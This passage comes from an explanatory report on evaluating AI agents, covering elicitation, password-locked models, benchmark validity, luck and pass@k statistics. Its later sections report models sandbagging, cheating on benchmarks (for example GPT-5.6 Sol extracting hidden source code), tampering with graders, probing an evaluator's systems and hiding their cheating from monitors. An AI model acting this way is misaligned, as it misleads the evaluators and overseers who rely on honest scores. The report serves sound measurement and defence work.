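or 7 percentage points. The highest of the 20 scores will typically be about 73%. If the evaluator picks that prompt and reports its score, 13 of those points come from choosing the luckiest result. On new faults, the same prompt would score about 60% again.

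Reading the failed runs can also lead evaluators to write instructions that suit only the test. An evaluator who has seen the leap-year fault may tell the agent to check the calendar rules first, which helps with similar faults but not with faults in a payroll program.

*Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on measuring AI, calls tuning on the tasks used for the reported score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It advises evaluators to divide the tasks into three sets with no overlap: 2 to 5 tasks to explore by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. The guidance is written mainly for tests simpler than those of agents, but this advice applies to agent tests too.

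When tasks are scarce, this split leaves few for the final test. Of the 50 faults, the evaluator might use 3 for exploring and 35 for tuning, which leaves 12. With one run on each, the measured success rate of an agent whose true rate is 60% would have a standard error of 14 percentage points. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and adds that the number of tuning tasks matters more than their share, so evaluators with a large collection can keep a larger share for the final test.

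NAAIMES tells evaluators not to look at the final set while they are tuning. METR's procedure follows this rule but lets evaluators correct spurious failures after the final runs, which gives them some control over the score. Publishing the score before and after those corrections would show readers how much the corrections changed it.

### How much later work has added

Evaluators can also judge whether they have done enough by looking at how much older models improved after their basic training. In 2024, METR measured this with 195 fairly easy tasks, including small programming jobs, server faults, research questions and rough estimates. Nobody had used these tasks to develop the agents. Each run had a limit of 500,000 tokens, by which point the scores had levelled off.

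METR began with a simple harness and changed only the model. It used GPT-4 from before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, then the March 2023 and June 2023 versions in turn. It then kept the June version and improved the harness in steps. The last harness produced eight possible actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them.

OpenAI's training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%, about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best harness. METR's own improvements raised the rate from 30% to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that evaluators need to train a model for basic agent work before testing it, but that large further gains are hard to get once a developer has done that training well. Performance was easier to lose, since two open-source harnesses did noticeably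 worse than METR's simplest one.

The measured gains could be too large. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained model, and it chose some groups of tasks because a similar agent could already solve a few of them. The gains could also be too small, since METR could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and left out several obvious techniques.

These agents are now outdated, and newer results differ on how much a strong model can still gain. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's usual harnesses with Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5. Neither product gave its model a longer time horizon, even though the companies had put far more work into them, which supports METR's earlier conclusion.

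In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found much larger differences on GAIA, a set of questions that AI assistants need tools and several steps to answer. Changing the harness moved the accuracy of one Claude Opus model by up to 28 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their harness, but on the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured harness. So evaluators can't assume that the elicitation gap will close by itself as models improve.

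Training may also be replacing part of what the harness does. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that developers now train models to choose what to try next, recover from a failed step and decide when to stop. Part of its evidence comes from DeepSeek V4, whose preview versions did about as well in a plain chat as in a basic coding environment. The final versions, which had much more training as coding agents, did clearly better in the coding environment. If this is right, an evaluator may not need an elaborate harness for such a model, but would badly underestimate it by testing it in a plain chat.

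### Testing the methods on a known answer

Evaluators can't tell from past gains how much ability they are still missing. To test an elicitation method, researchers need a model whose ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training each one to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, knowing from each model's score with the password how much there was to recover.

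The models had about 7 billion parameters. The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions from many subjects. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on good example answers, they recovered nearly all of the hidden performance on three of the four tasks. The exception was explaining mistakes, probably because the models couldn't imitate the reference explanations well. One training example was often enough for tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on examples from one subject often unlocked performance in others too.

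The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity. When trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama but often stayed well below their real ability, however many examples they got. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens some real safety tests. For instance, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on answers from an earlier version of Claude.

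They also tried reinforcement learning, which doesn't need examples. The model produces answers, and training strengthens the correct ones. This recovered most of the hidden ability on the two tasks that involved code. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model's visible answers were so poor that it rarely found a correct one to learn from. This is a problem for testing models whose hidden ability exceeds that of people, because nobody can write good examples for them and reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes produces a good answer.

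*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods and added a second type of test model whose hidden ability is harder to recover. One of the methods, activation steering, changes the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its parameters.

| Method | Multiple-choice questions, both types of model | Writing code, harder type of model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Recovered the ability | Failed |
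| Activation steering | Failed | Failed |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Recommended where possible | Recovered the ability |

Combining methods also seemed to help. An evaluator who had used only prompts on the coding task would have concluded that the model couldn't write the code.

Steering may work better than the earlier result suggests. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a different form of steering does as well as fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models. The earlier failure showed only that particular ways of steering didn't work. Fine-tuning is still the most widely adopted approach, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

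### How much a locked model resembles a real one

A password-locked model fails because researchers taught it a simple rule. The repair agent might fail because it never thinks of running the program, which is a different kind of problem. Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons why real hidden abilities could be harder to recover:

- They may depend on the context in much more complicated ways than a password.
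- With the password, most of the locked models imitated a separate model that researchers had trained specially for the task, so the hidden ability may have been unusually easy to bring out.
- The weak answers were still attempts at the task, which gave reinforcement learning something to build on.

They tested part of this worry with very small models that had never learned the full ability openly before being locked. These models took two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the number was still small.

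A lock that is easy to break also makes a method look better than it is. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that success on a model with such a lock is weak evidence that the method would work on a more capable one. But a lock that is too destructive may remove the ability, leaving nothing for any method to find. For a fair test, researchers have to confirm that the model still performs well under the condition that unlocks it.

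Evaluators don't have that confirmation in natural cases. If fine-tuning helps the repair agent, they can't tell directly whether the training uncovered an existing ability or taught a new one. The fewer examples the training took, the more likely the ability was already there.

I would use these experiments mainly to reject weak methods. If a method can't recover an ability that researchers know is there, it deserves little trust when it finds nothing in a real model. Even a method that passes may miss some abilities. METR suggests, but doesn't require, running its whole procedure on a password-locked model and checking that the lock doesn't change the final score.

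### When a system underperforms deliberately

The low scores discussed so far are accidental, but a system may also do worse on a test than it could because a low score serves some purpose. Researchers call this "sandbagging." The purpose may be the developer's, a case Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions. They also consider whether a future model with its own goals might underperform in safety tests.

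Repeating a test many times averages out ordinary bad luck, but deliberate underperformance can lower every run in the same way, so a consistently low score may look like solid evidence of inability. A larger budget doesn't necessarily help either. NAAIMES warns that models may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests they are being tested, and that they may recognise a test without saying so in their written reasoning.

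Fine-tuning gives evaluators some protection against deliberate underperformance, since it has recovered hidden abilities in the experiments with known answers. But those experiments didn't include a developer who was trying to defeat the evaluators' training. If evaluators can't rule out deliberate underperformance, they should treat the score as a minimum estimate of the agent's ability.

### What published studies test and report

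Many academic papers put in far less effort than this, and some start with a model that is already out of date. For *Frontier Lag*, an audit first released in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched the OpenAlex database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 whose records mentioned language models. They used a language model to sort the 112,303 results and kept 18,574 papers that had tested at least one named model on a practical task. The audit focused mainly on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

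For each paper, they compared the strongest model tested with the strongest one publicly available at the time. They measured the gap on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. In the median paper, the strongest model tested was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

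The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers didn't give the date of their tests. For those papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication. If the true delay was a year, the median gap falls to 3.83 points. Among 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. So the typical paper does lag behind, but perhaps by much less than the headline figure.

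The papers also left out much of what a reader would need to judge the elicitation. These figures come from the papers whose full text the audit could read:

| What the paper stated | Share of the papers to which it applied |
|---|---|
| The date of the tests | 18.4% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on or off | 21.2% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied to the model | 1.2% |

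Yet the audit estimates that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not learn that the researchers tested a small, older model with no tools.

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such choices could add up. They start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and apply nine downgrades, including an older model, less reasoning and a simpler harness, which bring the score down to 9.9%. The result is an illustration rather than an estimate, because only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements, and those three also involve a change of model.

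The audit didn't repeat any of the studies with newer models, so it doesn't show how many of their conclusions were wrong. It also found no clear difference in how far behind the models were between papers with negative conclusions and papers with positive ones. That counts against the idea that weak models explain most negative findings, although the comparison didn't cover prompts or tools.

### What a safety margin can cover

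Evaluators can't finish elicitation, so METR recommends adding a safety margin to the result. The margin allows for improvements that a developer might make before the next test or that someone might make after stealing the model.

Suppose a developer has promised stronger security once a model can solve half of a set of hacking tasks, and the model solves 38%. The developer could add a margin for ability that the test failed to bring out. A margin of 8 points, the gain from METR's own improvements to its GPT-4 agent in the 2024 experiment, would raise the score to 46%, and the developer wouldn't have to act. A margin of 25 points, about the gain from OpenAI's earlier training, would raise it to 63%, and the developer would have to strengthen security. METR didn't propose either number as a margin, and gains on fairly easy tasks may not carry over to hacking. Research cited by AISI also shows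 a wide range, with elicitation improving models as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have.

A margin works best for the sort of improvement that evaluators have measured before, such as better prompts, ordinary tools or another round of similar training. It also needs an expiry date. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on an earlier judgement that further small improvements to models like GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain serious risks. It did so after finding no important change in the new model's design, training incentives or what it could access. A large change in any of these would have called for a new assessment.

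A margin based on past gains can't cover a technique unlike anything evaluators have tried, or a budget far beyond the tested range when the success curve is still rising. Deliberate underperformance is even harder to allow for, because the gap between the score and the ability could be any size. METR asks evaluators to declare that their margin is large enough, and recommends checking later how well agents actually did. Without such checks, the margin is mostly a guess about how much the evaluators missed.

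## How can an agent pass a task without the ability it is meant to test?

Better elicitation can raise a score that is too low, but it can't correct one that is too high. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, where agents handle customers' requests, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran the do-nothing agent experiment in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They had studied 17 widely used tests of agents and turned the faults they found into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist.

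### Task validity and outcome validity

Most of the checklist serves two conditions:

- **Task validity:** an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested.
- **Outcome validity:** the grader reports a pass if and only if the agent solved the task.

A pass is good evidence of an ability only if the test has both task validity and outcome validity. Suppose an agent is asked to fix a company's program that gives wrong delivery dates, but a forgotten backup folder contains the repaired version. An agent that copies the repair produces correct dates, and the grader is right to pass it, but the task lacks task validity because the agent never had to find the fault. Now suppose there is no backup, but the grader checks only one order. The grader lacks outcome validity because it will pass a patch that gives the right date for only that order and leaves the program broken.

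Both conditions also rule out flaws that make an agent fail despite having the ability, such as the impossible tasks and overly strict tests that OpenAI found in the SWE-bench audits.

Some τ-bench customers ask for things the airline doesn't allow, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the grader passes it if the bookings are unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Whether this flaw is a failure of task validity or outcome validity depends on what counts as solving the task. If success means only leaving the bookings alone, the do-nothing agent solved the task without knowing the airline's rules, so task validity fails. If success includes recognising that the rules forbid the change, the grader passed an agent that hadn't solved the task, so outcome validity fails. Zhu and colleagues call the flaw a failure of task validity, but they list the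 checks it violates under outcome validity. Either way, the grader has to require something that an idle agent can't produce.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks: SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD and MLE-bench, which test programming and machine learning; Cybench, which tests hacking; GAIA, which has questions for AI assistants; and τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, in which agents operate websites and other software. Seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. These were the largest errors they newly measured:

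| Benchmark | Weakness | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can change the tests that grade it | Up to 100 points too high |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes every request that the agent should refuse | 38 points too high |
| KernelBench | The tests cover too few kinds of input | 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant text and accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
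| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites have changed since the developers wrote the grader | 28 points too low |

The first two errors are worst cases, the scores that an agent with no relevant ability could get. They don't measure how much the flaw raised any real agent's score. The figures for KernelBench and OSWorld come from work that real agents had submitted, so they are better evidence about published results.

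### Answers the agent remembers or looks up

Contamination means that a test's tasks or answers were in the model's training data. For example, OpenAI found in its audit that GPT-5.2 had memorized a parameter from a project's release notes. Evaluators can write new tasks, keep them private and replace them regularly, or change the details of old tasks to see whether the agent still succeeds.

An agent with internet access can also find the answer during the run. Hamin and Edelman call this solution contamination in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. They work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government as part of its standards agency, NIST. NIST's *Background* to their work reports that the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, the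 models' performance fell by about 15%.

The effect can be much larger. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 494 successful runs on Frontier Science, OpenAI's test of scientific research tasks. It found evidence of a shortcut in 331 of them (67%), and in most of those the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied from it. Runs that closely matched the source scored 0.850 on average, and the rest scored 0.403. Other differences between the two groups could explain some of that gap.

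Evaluators can remove names and other details that identify the source, or cut off the internet. But agents also have good reasons to go online. In CAISI's tests, they mostly did so to install software, and sometimes to read documentation. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline, but lets agents in hacking tests install software and visit approved websites. A stricter block could hide an ability that the agent would show with an ordinary connection.

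### Answers the agent can guess

An agent that knows nothing about calendars can guess which of four lines contains the leap-year fault and be right a quarter of the time. If a grader only searches a reply for the right answer, an agent can also pass by listing every possible answer. Zhu and colleagues found this grading flaw in another 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks.

Evaluators can fix this by asking for an answer with many possible values and rejecting replies that contain several answers. Before testing a real agent, they can also run one that does nothing, one that guesses, and one that lists every possible answer. Any task that these agents pass needs to be re-examined. The checklist also recommends looking for odd patterns in trial runs, such as agents that succeed only on the difficult tasks, because they may have found a shortcut.

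When a program generates the tasks, regularities in its output can reveal the answer. Shao and colleagues built an example in which the agent had to work out causes from data, and a predictable order in the data raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. The submitted code looked like reasonable statistics, and nobody could have spotted the problem without knowing how the data had been generated. Shuffling the data would remove the clue.

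### Answers and graders within the agent's reach

A coding agent must be able to read files, change them and run commands, so it can read any answers stored on the same computer and may be able to change a grader stored there. SWE-Lancer's 100-point error comes from this weakness. In one KernelBench case, correct results from an earlier step were still in memory when the agent's program ran.

The usual repairs keep the agent and the grader apart:

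- The evaluator keeps hidden tests and correct answers on another machine and copies over only the agent's finished work.
- If tests have to be on the agent's machine, the grader restores the originals before using them.
- The evaluator clears files and memory between tasks, and removes the project history if it contains the repair.

In *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (2026), the journalist Buntz describes what can happen without this separation. Hao Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to exploit weaknesses in eight benchmarks. It scored 100% or about 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, without solving a single task. The audit, published in April 2026, shows that a very high score on these benchmarks wasn't enough to prove any ability, though it doesn't show that ordinary agents got their scores this way.

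### Graders that check only the end state

Even a grader that the agent can't tamper with may check too little. In Shao and colleagues' audit, an agent was supposed to summarise a chapter but stopped after reading it. It hadn't tried to cheat, but the grader gave its empty submission full marks, even though the benchmark's own check had marked the submission as invalid.

A grader may also check for a sign of success that can appear even when the agent has failed. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack websites through known weaknesses. For one type of attack, its grader searched the database's log for a certain command but didn't check whether the command had run. This raised scores by 32.5 points. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to find the fault and corrected it.

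An agent can also actually produce the state the grader looks for, but in the wrong way. In CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, some agents passed by crashing the target server with a generic attack, without using the weakness the task was about.

Better graders check more of the outcome. For the repair agent, the grader could try orders from many years that the agent hasn't seen, and confirm that the dates that were right before are still right. To catch a correct result reached in the wrong way, evaluators have to look at how the agent worked. CAISI's instructions now require an attack to use the specified weakness, and CAISI suggests that evaluators have another model check runs for broken rules and fail any run that breaks one. Rules can also be too strict. In an earlier version of its instructions, CAISI told agents not to look up more information about the weakness, although human security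 researchers would normally download the program's source code and study it.

People can grade work that automatic checks can't. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Human experts are probably less likely than automatic checks to accept an empty or hard-coded answer, but expert grading is slow and expensive.

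### When agents leave the shortcut alone

A weakness in a task may have had no effect on the score. Shao and colleagues therefore ask three questions about a run. Did the test make a shortcut available? Did the agent use it? Did the grader give credit for the result? They call the first condition exposure. If all three answers are yes and there is a fair comparison, they measure the inflation as

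G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. If the repair agent repairs 60% of the faults when the backup folder is present and 35% after the evaluator deletes it, G is 25 points. In the five cases where Shao and colleagues had a suitable comparison, G ranged from 45 to 100 points. They chose those cases because a comparison existed, so the range isn't an estimate of typical inflation.

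The July 2026 study covers 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. A filter first picked out suspicious events in each run, such as an agent reading a file it shouldn't have needed. A language model then checked each event against the task's rules, the agent's work and the grader's record, and had to cite evidence for its verdict. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had also labelled, this method caught 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied from the source. It wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent had worked out the answer itself. Because the method misses some shortcuts, its counts may be too low.

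Shao and colleagues found a usable shortcut in 24 of the 36 tasks in AutoLab, a benchmark of long research and engineering tasks. They compared each task's instructions with how the developers had built the agent's workspace, what the agent could see there, what it did and how the grader scored it.

| Source of the shortcut | Exposed tasks |
|---|---|
| The software that runs, times and grades the agent's work | 11 |
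| Hidden information that the agent could read | 8 |
| Public answers | 4 |
| Predictable task data | 1 |

The first two rows account for 19 of the 24. Two mistakes were especially common. Developers put grading files in the agent's workspace, or they timed a program repeatedly on the same data, which would let the program store an answer and return it without redoing the work. Isolating the grading files and using fresh data for each timed run would fix many of these tasks.

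The study's abstract counts all 24 tasks as evidence of "exposures and reward hacking", but its appendix shows that several agents solved exposed tasks properly. One agent wrote a real program for combining two tables even though the workspace contained the values that the grader would check. Another wrote a real sorting program when it could have reused a stored answer. In one of the clearest cases of an agent taking a shortcut, it reproduced a published solution when it was supposed to search for one itself. Two thirds of AutoLab tasks therefore had an available shortcut, but agents took one in a smaller share of tasks.

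Shao and colleagues argue that a benchmark isn't valid just because current agents don't use its shortcuts, since a stronger agent may find and use them. They're right about the benchmark, but results from earlier agents can still count. If the record shows that an agent wrote a real sorting program, its pass is evidence that it can write one. Each new agent's pass needs the same check, though, which is a good reason to repair the task instead.

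### How often agents take shortcuts

CAISI searched the records of its past tests in 2025 for cheating. Successful cheating accounted for at least 0.3% of the records on Cybench, 0.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench. The search may have missed some cases, but the effect on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified scores was small.

More recent models try to cheat often enough to be a bigger problem. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model it examined in its hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate at 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI reads the records of its published tests by hand, and as far as it knows, no successful cheating has raised the scores it reports.

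AISI counts attempts to do something outside the task's scope or against its rules, even if they fail, while CAISI counts successes that defeat the evaluator's purpose, even if no rule forbade them and the model couldn't have known. CAISI's definition fits a test of ability better, because a false pass is misleading even if the agent did nothing wrong. AISI's is more useful for deciding how far to trust an agent with real work.

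It isn't clear that more capable models cheat more. AISI found no such trend and thinks training methods matter a great deal. In an experiment that NIST describes, more capable models generally did cheat more often, but the experiment used impossible versions of well-known tasks, which agents could pass only by cheating. Perhaps ability matters more when there is no honest way to pass.

Models differ in how often they cheat. On CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the rates range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. If two equally able agents take a test full of shortcuts, the one more willing to use them will score higher. The score then mixes capability with propensity to cheat, and penalises the agent that follows the instructions.

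Models in AISI's experiments didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI relies on human readers and a second model to monitor the runs. CAISI does something similar, and found that its monitoring models worked better when shown the intended solution.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

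In June 2026, METR published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which shortcuts made the result almost useless. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

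| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

Suppose the repair agent works on 40 short faults and 10 long ones. It repairs 36 of the short ones and fails on 4. Of the long ones, it repairs 1, fails on 1, and takes a shortcut on the other 8. It scores 90% on the short faults however the evaluator counts shortcuts, because it took none there. On the long faults, it scores 10% if shortcuts count as failures, 90% if they count as successes, and 50% if the evaluator drops them.

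The eight runs with shortcuts don't show whether the agent could have made the repairs, because it may not have tried to make them honestly. Counting these runs as failures can therefore understate its ability. If it could have made four of the eight repairs, its true success rate is 50%, and the measured rate is 40 points too low. Counting the runs as successes overstates the rate, because it credits the agent with eight repairs it never made.

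Dropping the eight runs assumes that they would have gone like the two that remain. If an agent turns to shortcuts when it is stuck, the remaining runs will be the ones that were going well, so they will overstate its ability. Stopping hopeless runs early causes the same problem.

Dropping runs also removes evidence where the evaluator needs it most, on the long tasks. Shortcuts are likely to be concentrated there, because an agent has little reason to look for one in a task it can finish in a few minutes. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks because the agent cheated in every run. Its estimate of 71 hours therefore depended heavily on the shorter tasks, which give little evidence of where a strong model begins to fail. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

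METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and the highest is far outside the range its tasks can measure. A shortcut that nobody notices counts as a success under all three rules, so even the usual rule depends on catching the cheating. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions and the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have got different figures from the same tasks.

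METR judged the model on other evidence instead. OpenAI's benchmark results and the general trend in AI progress suggested that Sol wasn't much more capable than the best existing models, and METR concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. The judgement is reasonable, but it relies partly on scores from the company whose model was being tested. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post, although METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

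The best remedy would be to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, because no scoring rule can replace the missing evidence. But this takes time, and an agent that cheats as readily as Sol may find another loophole. Until the reruns are done, an evaluator can publish the scores under all three rules, as METR did, so that readers can see how much the results depend on the choice of rule.

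### Is finding a shortcut an ability?

The agent that got full marks for an empty summary showed no ability, but Sol needed considerable skill to find hidden source code and recognise the answer in it. Recording Sol's result simply as a failure seems harsh, particularly if the shortcut was harder to find than the intended solution.

A shortcut usually requires a different skill from the one being tested. An agent that copies a repair from the company's backup folder has shown that it can search a computer, but not that it can trace a wrong date to the leap-year rule. Harding and Sharadin's test supports the same conclusion. If the evaluator puts a different fault in the program but leaves the old backup in place, an agent that was copying will install the wrong repair. The shortcut therefore can't count as a success when the claim is that the agent can repair faults.

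A run that doesn't show the tested ability may still be evidence for another claim. One of AISI's hacking tasks was impossible because of a mistake in the set-up. The model being tested ran code on an outside service and used it to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alarm. The attempt failed and had nothing to do with the task. But an institute that wants to know what a model might do to real computer networks would learn more from that run than from many ordinary passes, because it is evidence of what the model is inclined to do and of some of what it knows how to do.

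Whether an action counts as a shortcut also depends on the job. A company whose program has a known fault would be pleased if its agent found the official repair online and installed it, as programmers do every day. The company could count that as a success in a test of routine maintenance. In a test of whether the agent can repair faults that nobody has solved before, the downloaded repair would be no evidence either way, and the company would have to run the task again without the internet.

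## How can luck be told from skill?

An agent can also pass by luck, without taking a shortcut. Suppose the repair agent doesn't understand why the delivery dates are wrong and changes a different line in each run, and one of those changes happens to correct the leap-year rule. The grader correctly passes that run because the program now works, but the pass is poor evidence that the agent could fix the program again.

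Runs of the same agent differ because a language model picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 runs in all. At temperature zero a model should always pick the most probable token, yet scores varied about as much as at the higher temperature, because the computers that run a model introduce tiny numerical differences.

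A small difference early in a run can decide how it ends. In two runs at temperature zero, an agent wrote the same first 93 tokens, then worded its next thought slightly differently in each. In one run it searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while in the other it searched the whole directory and succeeded.

Setting the temperature to zero cut one agent's score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so an evaluator who does this to remove luck may be testing a weaker agent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller's guide to the statistics of model tests, advises against changing the temperature for this purpose. Repeating the runs is a better way to reduce the effect of luck.

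### Successes in five runs

Suppose the repair agent has a 20% chance of fixing a certain fault in any one run. In five independent runs, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

and the chance that it succeeds at least twice is

1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 26%

The same arithmetic for other agents shows what an evaluator gains by asking for two successes instead of one.

| Chance of success in one run | At least one success in five | At least two in five | Five in five |
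|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 20% | 67% | 26% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 97% | 81% | 3% |
| 80% | Almost 100% | 99% | 33% |

If an agent gets five attempts at each of 50 faults and has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, an evaluator who requires one success per fault will credit it with about 11 of them. Requiring two successes reduces that to about one. For this reason, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only after two successes.

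The stricter rule misses an agent with a real 20% chance of success about three times in four. That may not matter to a company choosing a repair agent, but it matters a great deal when the task is breaking into a network, because an attacker can keep trying. The rule also gives the same result for an agent that succeeds twice in five runs as for one that succeeds every time.

Five runs give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate. An agent that succeeds in all five could have a true rate of only 55%, since an agent with that rate succeeds five times in a row about one time in twenty. By the same reasoning, five failures don't rule out a true rate of 45%.

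### At least once, or every time

Evaluators use two measures to summarize repeated runs. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. The second, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has c successes in n runs of a task, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The evaluator then averages the result over all tasks.

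Say the repair agent fixes a fault in 6 runs out of 10, and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. Only 4 of them contain no success, so pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 97%. In 20 of them all three runs succeed, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%. A simpler method uses the observed 60% success rate to calculate 1 − 0.4³ and 0.6³, which gives 94% and 22%, but on average it understates pass@k and overstates pass^k.

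*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the formula for pass@k along with Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. The measure itself comes from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

pass@k suits a claim that an agent *can* do something, particularly when something outside the agent can pick out the successful attempt. Without such a checker, most of the benefit disappears. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt and 77.5% when the tests chose the best of 100. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%.

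The value of k also needs a limit. As k grows, pass@k approaches 100% on every task where the agent has any chance of success, even if the agent is Harding and Sharadin's program that picks tokens at random.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k because a company that uses an agent to serve customers needs it to handle the same request correctly every time. On the benchmark's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was only about 25%.

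Pass^k is a suitable measure for claims that people can rely on an agent. It matters most when the agent repeats the same job, such as refunding an order. A repair agent meets most faults only once, and a company can use the ordinary success rate to predict how many it will fix. Pass^k still helps the company decide which kinds of fault the agent can handle without having its work checked.

Pass@5 and pass^5 can be far apart for the same agent. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, had a single-run score of 34.4% in one harness, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Reporting only one of these numbers could make the model look strong or weak.

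### More runs or more tasks?

If GPT-4o had a 61% chance of solving each retail task, it would succeed in all eight runs on only about 2% of them (0.61⁸ ≈ 0.02). The actual figure was about 25%, so it must solve some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. A score therefore varies both because the same agent does better in some runs than in others and because some tasks suit it better than others.

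Similar total scores can hide variation in which tasks an agent solves from run to run. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of an early coding agent on the same benchmark, with scores between 17.3% and 18.7%. Across the six runs, the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once, so it was solving partly different tasks each time.

Suppose an evaluator picks N tasks at random from a large collection and runs the agent n times on each. The standard error, which measures how far the score typically falls from the score on the whole collection, is

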